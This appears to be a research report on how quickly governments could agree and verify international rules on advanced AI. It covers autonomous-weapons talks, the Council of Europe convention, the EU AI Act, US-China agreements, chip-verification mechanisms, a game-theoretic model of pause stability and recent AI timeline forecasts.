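In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Anton Leicht doubts that governments will agree on AI treaties before powerful systems are in use. He argues that the United States needs little from other countries on AI governance because it can deal with most of its concerns through its own laws. The United States and China both guard their leading models too closely to welcome inspectors, and smaller powers have little influence over either country.

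He also expects early agreements to break down as governments learn more about AI. A negotiation that begins with deepfakes and copyright may end with military strategy. By then, more senior politicians will be in charge and will distrust what their officials agreed. His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law about products. He says it almost failed when AI became politically important and leaders reopened the compromises.

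Leicht therefore expects international rules to follow visible trouble, such as a cyberattack or pathogen made with AI, rogue actors with dangerous systems, or an arms race that becomes too expensive. He thinks there will be many small opportunities for agreement, each on a narrow problem, and that some problems will never get one. He attributes the Washington treaty, one of his examples, to a change in incentives, since Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships.

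That account is right that arguments alone had not stopped the race, and the failure of 1927 supports this. But the account leaves out the choice between two American plans. If Hughes had brought the admirals' figures to Washington, the same conditions might have led to a much weaker treaty or none.

Timing is a more serious problem. Chernobyl did not make other reactors more dangerous, so the world lost little by waiting five months for a convention. AI systems could improve a great deal in five months, especially if they were already doing much of the research. If an agreement becomes politically possible only after serious harm, even a quick one might come too late.

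A quick agreement might also leave out the countries that matter most. This would be more damaging for the most advanced AI, where the United States and China lead, than it is for landmines, which many countries had made or used. Leicht writes that without the United States most international AI agreements "would be a farce". The quick treaties of 1922, 1963 and 2010 did include the main rivals, but those governments kept the treaties narrow, and a narrow treaty may not cover the worst danger.

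Haste can also produce bad rules. Leicht cites the 1919 Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because leaders who wanted to punish Germany sidelined their expert advisers. The 1986 convention had milder faults, mainly vague terms and a voluntary rule for weapons. The partial test ban may have weakened the pressure for a complete ban by ending most of the fallout that had alarmed the public.

Leicht nevertheless wants more preparation, but of a different kind. He thinks most current proposals need a long institutional build-up and suit a political climate that won't last. He would rather have short, separable proposals "in the drawer", written in the language of the field they affect, so that tired leaders at a crisis summit could adopt one without the rest. He would also spend more on explaining AI to governments that might host or broker a deal, such as Switzerland, Qatar and India. A donor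 who agreed would move money away from designing large new institutions but would still spend some money now.

### How much did preparation cause?

The six agreements are all successes, so they can't show how often preparation goes to waste. The effects of preparation and political will are also hard to separate, because governments that want a treaty pay people to draft one. Austria wrote its landmine text because it already wanted a ban. A draft may therefore precede a treaty without doing much to cause it.

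A better test would compare similar shocks with and without earlier work. Three Mile Island happened before the IAEA's guidelines and Chernobyl after them, and only Chernobyl led to conventions. But Chernobyl was also far worse and spread radiation across Europe, which could explain the difference without the guidelines.

The two test ban drafts and the 1927 conference show that good preparation is not enough when a major power rejects the central terms. The clearest evidence that preparation matters comes from Washington in 1921, where the officials preparing for the conference chose between two plans, and their choice roughly halved the proposed fleets. So preparation probably affects what governments sign more than whether they sign. For a donor, the quality of a proposal is therefore as important as having one ready.

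## How quickly have governments agreed rules for AI?

The European Union took a little over three years to pass a law on AI, and the United Nations set up a forum for discussing AI within a year of governments agreeing to have one. Both took much less time than the decade or more assumed in the argument from lead times. But the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems, have not accepted any binding international limit on them. A donor needs to know whether this is because treaties are slow or because the two governments don't want one.

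### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of discussion

The oldest of these efforts concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss them, and experts first met in May 2014. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munitions bans had each given up on this forum because it decides by consensus. Any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

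In 2023, ten years into the process, the members told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording left open whether the result would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a draft and kept revising it. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 countries said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate from this draft, and a year later the number had passed 70.

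In October 2026 seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution, which Løvold took as evidence of broad support for controls. Halfway through the review conference in November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding agreement.

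The conference ended on 21 November with governments agreeing only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Formal talks on a treaty have arguably still not opened, because nobody has a clear mandate to write one.

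Even a strict treaty on these weapons would do little to regulate the most capable AI systems. It would apply only to weapons, and a drone can select a target with far simpler software than a leading language model.

### A convention and a regional law

The first binding treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Work on it began in 2019 with a committee that studied whether such a treaty was feasible. On 30 June 2022 the organisation's Committee of Ministers asked a successor committee to write one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Negotiators were discussing a "zero draft" that September. *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives their deadline as November 2023. They finished the text in March 2024, four months late,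 and the ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part in the negotiations, but the Council of Europe does not list China among the participants.

Ratification has been slower than drafting. Eunews reported that the organisation's secretary general hoped for quick ratification when the convention opened for signature in September 2024. Two years later it had 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but only the European Union had ratified it. A Dutch government register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, still listed no other ratification in late October 2026.

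The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The European Union isn't a member, so its ratification wouldn't count toward those three. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification. It is not yet in force and cannot be before February 2027.

Once in force, the treaty will still leave the most capable systems largely unregulated. The official text (Council of Europe, 2024) asks governments to make their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, and that exclusion would cover much of the work of training a new model.

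Each government may either apply the convention's principles to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the European Union said it would rely on its own AI law. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, argued that the convention's unclear scope threatens legal certainty, and that the risk is more serious because companies do so much of the development of AI.

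Governments could add specific obligations later, since this is a framework convention. But it would be harder to tighten than the Montreal Protocol, whose parties can strengthen existing limits by vote. An amendment to the AI convention takes effect only after every party has accepted it. China didn't help write the convention, so it could join only if it were invited and every existing party consented.

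The European Union's AI Act, which isn't a treaty, does more. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, lawmakers completed it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The original proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Lawmakers added such rules during the negotiations, mostly after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Because a bill was already before the legislature, they could turn a new concern into law in less than two years.

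Those rules apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, including American and Chinese ones. Providers of the most powerful models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

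Other parts of the Act may take effect later than planned. Duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were originally due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

Of the measures in this record, the Act comes closest to a binding constraint on the most capable systems, which is evidence against the premise that governance works only through treaties. But it doesn't limit how capable a model may be, it excludes military uses, and it generally doesn't cover research on a model before release. A company could also keep its strongest model out of Europe.

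### Forums at the United Nations and in China

The United Nations has been fairly quick to create forums for discussing AI. In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding declaration, to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on its governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence but do not make rules.

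The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first two-day session in Geneva in July 2026. Its chairs published an 18-page summary in September, and the next session will take place in New York in May 2027. Every UN member can take part, and participation creates no obligations. Joris de Mooij argues in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that this openness gives the forum its legitimacy but makes it hard to get beyond what all countries already accept. He expects the next chairs to work towards common understandings on priority areas, which would still be several steps short of a treaty.

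In July 2025, China proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and suggested basing it in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised sharing AI's benefits and coordinating governance, and did not include limits on the most capable systems. The organisation could give China and its partners a place to develop common standards. It could not constrain American companies unless the United States joined and accepted such limits, which seems unlikely given that China founded the body.

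The panel could matter more than its lack of legal power suggests. In the ozone case, regular scientific reviews helped governments tighten a weak agreement. But those governments already had limits to tighten, and there are no international limits on the most capable AI.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two more agreements followed in the autumn of 2026, under Donald Trump.

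At a three-day summit in Washington in September, China and the US agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that the one-page Chinese statement had few details, though some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

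The White House called the new talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which makes them sound more ambitious than they are. Trump dislikes the term "AI" and prefers "super intelligence", as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. The Chinese version says "AI Dialogue". Both governments said the talks were for exchanging views on AI's risks and benefits.

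After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers more than the nuclear understanding of 2024 but is vaguer, since being "involved" could mean approving every strike or merely switching a system on. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how it would work.

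At the same meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presents these as contrasting approaches. They may differ less in practice, because Xi risks little by calling for cooperation while the United States refuses it, and nobody has tested whether China would let foreigners inspect its leading companies.

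Neither of the 2026 agreements limits what companies may build, but they may still lead to further agreements. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline for emergencies, and five weeks later they settled the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they already had a complete draft of that treaty to work from. The United States and China have not published any such draft for AI.

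### Slow procedure or lack of will?

The table compares AI rules with the four historical regimes, in years. For the AI Act, "legal force" means the date the law took effect, and the figure in brackets is the time to the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

| Agreement | Count starts at | Start to agreed text | Agreed text to legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First meeting, 2014 | None after 12.5 | – |
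| Council of Europe convention | Drafting mandate, 2022 | 1.9 | Not in force after 2.5 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, 2021 | 3.1 | 0.1 (2.1) |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Global Digital Compact, 2024 | 0.9 | Not binding |
| IAEA Statute | Formal talks, 1955 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Superpower drafts, 1965 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | 12.5 | 4.7 |
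| Montreal Protocol | Final talks, 1986 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

When governments had a mandate to write rules, they wrote them about as fast for AI as they had for nuclear energy. The Council of Europe adopted its convention about five years after feasibility work began in 2019. The AI Act took a little over five years from proposal to enforcement against the largest models. Neither case shows that AI rules take decades. But the urgency of AI has not sped up the process either, since the convention has already waited longer to enter into force than three of the four older treaties did.

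The figures for autonomous weapons and for limits on the most capable systems need a different reading, because they include time governments have spent refusing to agree. That refusal could end next year or never. The real lead time is the delay that would remain if every government involved wanted an agreement tomorrow, since officials would still have to draft a text, translate it, consult their ministries and get it through their parliaments.

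The EU's AI Act would have needed most of its five years even if every member state had been willing. European lawmakers had to reconcile hundreds of amendments, and companies needed time to prepare. No single member state could veto the law, so one unwilling government could not delay it indefinitely.

The delays in ratifying the convention seem to have different causes. The European Union ratified it 20 months after signing, and its parliament gave consent only two months before ratification, which looks like ordinary procedure. Switzerland is still working out how to implement and ratify the convention, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The United States signed under Biden, but after Trump's remarks in Shenzhen there is little reason to think that its delay is merely procedural.

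On autonomous weapons, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer blamed the pace of diplomacy itself, saying after the November conference that "Diplomats are very slow." But the seven countries wanted a draft in 2027 and Schialer proposed 2028, which suggests that the dispute over procedure accounted for about one year. Most of the other thirteen years reflect disagreement about whether to have binding rules at all.

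The two kinds of delay are hard to separate because the consensus rule lets one unwilling government slow down all the others. States that want a treaty could leave the forum, as they did over landmines, and might move as fast as they did then. But they would probably have to proceed without Russia and the United States, two of the governments whose weapons the treaty is meant to control.

Agreements on the most capable AI systems have involved hardly any formal procedure that could be timed. Trump and Xi needed only a summit to agree on a communication channel, and no parliament or drafting committee has been holding back a stricter agreement. The lack of limits therefore shows that at least one of the two governments has not wanted such an agreement, rather than that it takes a long time to write.

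A donor who funds the drafting of a treaty in advance can therefore help shorten the procedure, but the draft won't make an unwilling government negotiate. Efforts to change a government's mind might start negotiations sooner, and so might an election, a serious accident or the new president who will take office in January 2029. The history of treaties doesn't give a typical duration for any of these.

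The distinction is not always clear, since a government may refuse a limit only because it has no good way to check on its rival. The AI agreements so far avoid this problem. The international ones have no foreign inspectors, and the EU enforces its Act only against companies that want access to its market. Their lead times are therefore a poor guide to how long an agreement would take if the United States and China had to check on each other.

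## How long would a verified agreement on AI take?

If the United States and China both wanted to limit AI, their inspectors could start counting chips in known data centers almost at once. Reliable tools for checking what the chips are doing would probably take several years to build, and the negotiations might take as long. But it could take even longer for both governments to want such an agreement.

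### Do the nuclear precedents transfer to AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works usually justify the comparison on the grounds that both technologies could cause harm on a large scale and have civilian and military uses. They also point to large differences. AI is mostly software and changes quickly, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology early on. No event like Hiroshima has convinced governments that AI is dangerous.

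Hatz defends the analogy against critics who conclude that these differences make it useless, because many writers use it for purposes other than copying nuclear institutions. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, or cite the Baruch Plan to show that governments once took radical proposals seriously. These uses don't require the two technologies to be closely alike.

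The eleven years from Ireland's proposal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be a good forecast for an AI agreement only if similar things would delay it. One cause of the treaty's delay, the Soviet Union's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, has no obvious equivalent in AI. It makes more sense to ask which causes of speed and delay also apply to AI.

### What would speed up an AI agreement, and what would slow it down?

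An agreement could start with very few countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty whose governing council would at first have two members, the United States and China. Trade talks with fewer parties tend to finish sooner, so starting with two countries should shorten the negotiations. But Scher and colleagues estimate that if only these two stopped advancing their AI, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years. Other countries would therefore have to join soon, and the draft relies on incentives, export controls and sanctions to bring them in.

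The supply of AI chips is also concentrated. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that a handful of companies produce the most advanced chips in fewer than 20 facilities. Inspectors could track new chips from there to the data centers that use them, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. Sastry and colleagues, cited by Hatz, describe limits to this comparison. Chips aren't radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. A thief can also copy the file of numbers that makes a trained model work, which has no close nuclear parallel.

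Negotiators could save some drafting time by reusing provisions from existing treaties. The text by Scher and colleagues takes its short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and its ban on interfering with satellites and other remote monitoring from a 1972 missile treaty. But drafting has rarely been the slowest part of making a treaty, and the IAEA's Statute, for example, was drafted quickly.

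Private ownership of AI chips would probably slow an agreement. Millions of these chips were in use by late 2024, and no central authority was tracking them. Governments would need legal powers to find them and inspect the companies that own them. The closest nuclear parallel is the long dispute over safeguards in West European and Japanese industry.

Dual use also makes the inspectors' job harder. A treaty can ban chemical weapons, but the chips that train a dangerous model can also run a harmless chatbot. Inspectors therefore have to find out what the chips are used for as well as where they are, which could expose a company's models or a government's secrets. Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety, which Hatz reviews, found that more complex technologies required more trust between governments, because sharing information about them risked giving away more.

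Governments also lack a shared view of the risk. In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, Wasil (2024) points out that the IAEA rested on agreement that nuclear weapons were a real threat, while experts still argue about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe. He also warns that inspectors can report a violation but can't punish it. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, two years after it took effect, and Russia blocked tougher action against Syria over chemical weapons. The countries inspected under an AI agreement would include the two powers best able to enforce it.

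The advantages mostly concern drafting and tracking hardware, while the lack of a shared view affects whether serious talks start at all.

### How long would the verification take to build?

The political lead time runs from when governments start to take the danger seriously to when they sign an agreement. The technical lead time runs from the start of serious engineering to working methods that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimated the technical lead time. They left out most of the political lead time by imagining that governments everywhere cared about AI as much as the United States cared about terrorism after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They called their assumptions "very optimistic" and had low confidence in most of their figures.

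The table gives their estimates for several mechanisms. The last column shows where the work is serial, meaning the steps have to happen in order and more money can't speed it up much.

| Mechanism | Time to design and put in place | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips in declared data centers | Could start immediately | Governments grant access |
| Register of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | Owners report their chips |
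| Expiring licences in the software of existing chips | 1–3 years | A secure start-up process, plus cameras or seals against tampering |
| Protected areas of a chip that run only approved code | 1–4 years | Security tests, and possibly new chips |
| Seals and cameras that reveal tampering | 1–5 years | Access to the chips, or new chips |
| Location checks that time a chip's replies | 2–4 years | A secret key that nobody can extract from the chip |
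| Secure processor attached to each AI chip | 2–5 years | A vetted design, then a tamper-proof case, then access to the chips |

The location check works because signals take time to travel. Servers around the world contact a chip, and the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. But if someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device can answer in its place, so the check is of little use until engineers secure the key.

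The last mechanism is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It puts a small secure processor beside an AI chip and seals both in a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what is in the AI chip's memory or control which other chips the AI chip exchanges data with. A simpler version that only reports location might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

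Some of this work, such as deploying FlexHEGs, has to be done in sequence. Engineers have to design the processor, and each government has to be convinced that the other hasn't hidden a way around it. Factories can then produce it, and technicians have to find the existing chips before they can attach it. Building the same functions into new chips would avoid that search, but new chips take more than a year to make up most of the world's computing power.

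Governments can avoid some of the delay by accepting more intrusive inspections because, as Scher and Thiergart stress, physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, inspectors could limit the flow of data between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently train a large model together. This would need only small changes to existing equipment and wouldn't reveal any code. The technical lead time therefore depends partly on whether governments will let foreign inspectors into their data centers.

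*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also looked at how ready the methods are. It described six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Each layer could verify compliance on its own if governments implemented it fully, and together the layers would cover one another's weak points.

Three layers depend on people and need little preparation:

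- Whistleblower programmes protect employees who report violations. They work only if someone who knows about a violation is willing to talk.
- Interviewers can question staff and look for inconsistencies, but some people lie well.
- Intelligence agencies can search for hidden projects without the other side's consent, although other countries may find the results hard to check.

The other three depend on hardware, and a determined government could probably evade them until engineers make substantial progress:

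- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do. Designers have to develop and vet these features, find a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its design, and persuade the leading chipmakers to adopt them. Owners may then have to replace older chips.
- Network taps could copy the data that passes between chips, so that software can compare it with the work the owner has declared. Nobody has yet shown that such software can catch every false declaration.
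- Sensors could estimate how much work a data center has done, for instance from its power use. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on computers both sides trust and check that everything adds up. An owner might still design code or data to fool the rerun.

Separate teams could work on all six layers at once, so the total time depends on when enough of them are good enough, not on the sum of the times for each. Within each hardware layer, the steps still have to be done one after another.

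The figures from 2024 count from the start of a serious effort, so the tools aren't necessarily two years closer just because two years have passed. According to Baker and colleagues, many of these technologies still didn't exist in July 2025 or had never faced a serious attack.

### When does early engineering save time?

Suppose governments become willing to negotiate after *W* years, the talks take *N* years, and the verification tools take *R* years to build. If engineers start now, the agreement can begin to work after

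max(*W* + *N*, *R*) years.

If they wait until governments are willing, it takes

*W* + max(*N*, *R*) years.

In a hypothetical case, states become willing to make an agreement after three years, and the verification tools take four years to build. If talks begin then and last one year, a working agreement takes four years if engineering starts now, or seven if it starts only once states are willing. If the talks last four years, the agreement takes seven years either way. Starting the engineering early shortens the wait only if the talks would otherwise finish before the tools are ready, as they might after a shock.

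The formula leaves out a way engineering could help even when talks are slow. Scher and Thiergart think good verification can make governments more willing to agree, which would reduce *W* or *N*.

### A forecast of four years to a signed agreement

A 2023 forecast estimated the political lead time for a treaty between the United States and China on the riskiest training runs. The count starts when politicians and the public in both countries become so worried about AI that extreme measures are possible, whether through a disaster or a gradual change in opinion. The forecast gave about a 40% chance that the two countries would then negotiate seriously, provided that advocates also pushed hard. In those cases, the estimate was about four years to a signed agreement, with a 90% interval of two to eight years.

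The forecaster first took a weighted average of five groups of past agreements, which came to 4.5 years. The groups were:

- nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow, which took 3.4 years on average (10% of the weight)
- the first treaties on major categories of nuclear weapons, at 3.9 years (20%)
- safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA, at 9.4 years (20%)
- multilateral agreements of all kinds since 1945, at 2.9 years (20%)
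- multilateral security agreements that a great power proposed, at 3.2 years (30%).

He then shortened the estimate slightly, mainly because frightened leaders should act quickly.

Leaving out the safeguards agreements changes the average substantially, to about 3.3 years with the same weights. Including them is reasonable because an AI agreement would also have to settle how inspectors treat a valuable industry. But their figures run from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the safeguards took effect, while most of the others end at signature, so the average mixes two different lead times.

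The forecast also gave a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be fully in force or governments would mostly be following it informally. That could be true of the simplest inspections, but it is much less likely for hardware that needs two to five years of development, unless engineers start well before the signing.

The four years would start only once the American government is worried enough, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen gave little sign that it is. An estimate of when a treaty might exist has to include the wait for that change, and allow for the 60% chance that serious talks don't follow even then.

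### What schedules have people proposed?

Scher and colleagues describe a six-stage path to their treaty but give no dates. They present it as one possible route and don't recommend it.

1. The United States and China make a joint declaration, begin tracking chips and start research on verification.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and give notice of large training runs.
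3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways to check how chips are used.
4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the pause to work out how to develop superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it.

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a channel for AI incidents, which resembles part of the second stage. But they haven't announced any exchange of confidential reports or notice of training runs, and some of the first stage is also missing.

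The draft is much more precise about what happens after the treaty takes effect. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of those that use more than 10²². Authorities would also have to find all groups of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The largest groups would have the earliest deadlines.

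| Size of group, in H100 chips | Deadline for registration | Time the group needs to reach the banned level |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | About a day, or less |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | Up to 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | Up to 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | Up to 2 years |

The deadlines roughly match the time a group of chips would need to complete a banned training run. They are possible only because the draft has much of the work done before the first day. Governments would already be training inspectors and tracking every group of more than 1,000 H100s, and companies could install cameras in advance. The schedule therefore covers only the last part of the technical lead time.

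The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a longer schedule called Plan A. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and each country trains models only in audited facilities.

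Plan A allows six years between the deal and the pause. Scher and Thiergart expect FlexHEGs to take two to five years, so engineers could build them in time even if they didn't start until 2029. The plan is more demanding politically, because both governments would have to agree within about three years. It would also work only if AI stayed below the level of top experts until 2035, or the pause would come too late.

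### How long would an agreement last?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, argues that a pause gets harder to maintain over time even if neither country cheats, because both keep adding computing power. If one later restarts in secret, it will have more chips than when the pause began and can advance faster, leaving the other less time to notice and respond.

His model has a leader and a follower who is six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. It learns less from the leader as it gets closer, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader who had stopped completely. Computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after a year the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7, although its visible distance from the leader hasn't changed.

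Each country can cooperate or cheat by secretly advancing. In the example, each gets 2.5 if both cooperate and 1.0 in an open race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, while its cooperating rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme, and both get 1.0.

Inspectors find a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month. If the other country has *w* months in which to respond, the chance that they find it in time is

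1 − exp(−*m* × *w*).

A country will cooperate only if cheating doesn't pay better on average. With these values, that requires

*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* ≈ 0.383 / *w*.

When the time to respond halves, the amount of monitoring has to double. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring can be both sufficient and acceptable to the two countries only if *w* is at least 6.9 months.

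After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower's catch-up time is below 6.9 months, and enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains. The table shows how far that date moves when Gan changes one part of the example.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
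| Responding to an alarm takes one month | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research | 25.5 |
| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

The example assumes a pause of 36 months. The figure of 31.8 months marks when too little of that pause remains for a secret programme to catch up before the planned restart, not when cooperation fails. The model doesn't cover a breakdown after that.

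These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of cooperation, racing and cheating for illustration and took other inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He also assumed that the leader always has 12 months to respond, that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and that a follower who overtakes the leader gains a decisive advantage. The last assumption is doubtful even within the model, because after the planned restart the leader would still be first to build AI better than the top human experts. The model shows only that cooperation is possible, so both countries might still race.

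The general result is more robust than the dates, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow. If the agreement also limited the production of new chips, the time to respond would shrink more slowly or not at all. Governments would find such a limit expensive, because people also want chips for permitted uses.

The 18.9 months begin when the pause does, so a four-year negotiation wouldn't count against them. How long an agreement takes to reach is a separate question from how long it lasts. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, far longer than the basic example can support, so it would need cheaper monitoring, quicker responses or other changes to the terms. Research that makes monitoring cheaper could therefore matter even if it didn't lead to an earlier signing.

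Better software creates a similar problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a threshold of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. Their draft therefore also bans some research on AI methods. Governments would have to enforce that ban mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They could use these methods immediately, but nobody knows how well they would work.

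## In which AI timelines does money spent now change the outcome?

Money spent on a treaty now makes the most difference if transformative AI arrives around when the treaty would otherwise be ready. If AI arrives much sooner, a modest head start won't be enough, and if it arrives much later, the treaty would probably be in place anyway. Even for a treaty that takes ten years, early work can make more difference if AI is nine years away than if it is nineteen.

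### When do forecasters expect transformative AI?

Forecasts made in 2026 of when advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to the second half of the century. The earliest come from the AI Futures Project, whose *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI able to replace all of a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

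A report on Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, did the most to change the minds of Lifland and colleagues. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

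The economics writer Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but later became less comfortable with them. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that extra computing power for experiments may explain about as much of the acceleration as AI's help does. He also distrusts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported. He calculated that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to use the latest AI instead of an older model. He thinks that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

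His other main objection is that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon match experts in every other field, where progress may depend on collecting data from the outside world. That could delay the effects on society by years, but the delay would do little to help someone who wants a treaty in force before AI takes over AI research.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody slows AI development. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

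Surveys give later dates. The median respondent in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date is 2050, and the median for superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) is 2047. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July, Ord still thought transformative AI was probably a decade away.

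| Forecast | Date made | What arrives | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Fully automated AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027, likely by the end of 2028 |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Undated | AGI | Best guess 2032, 90% by 2040 |
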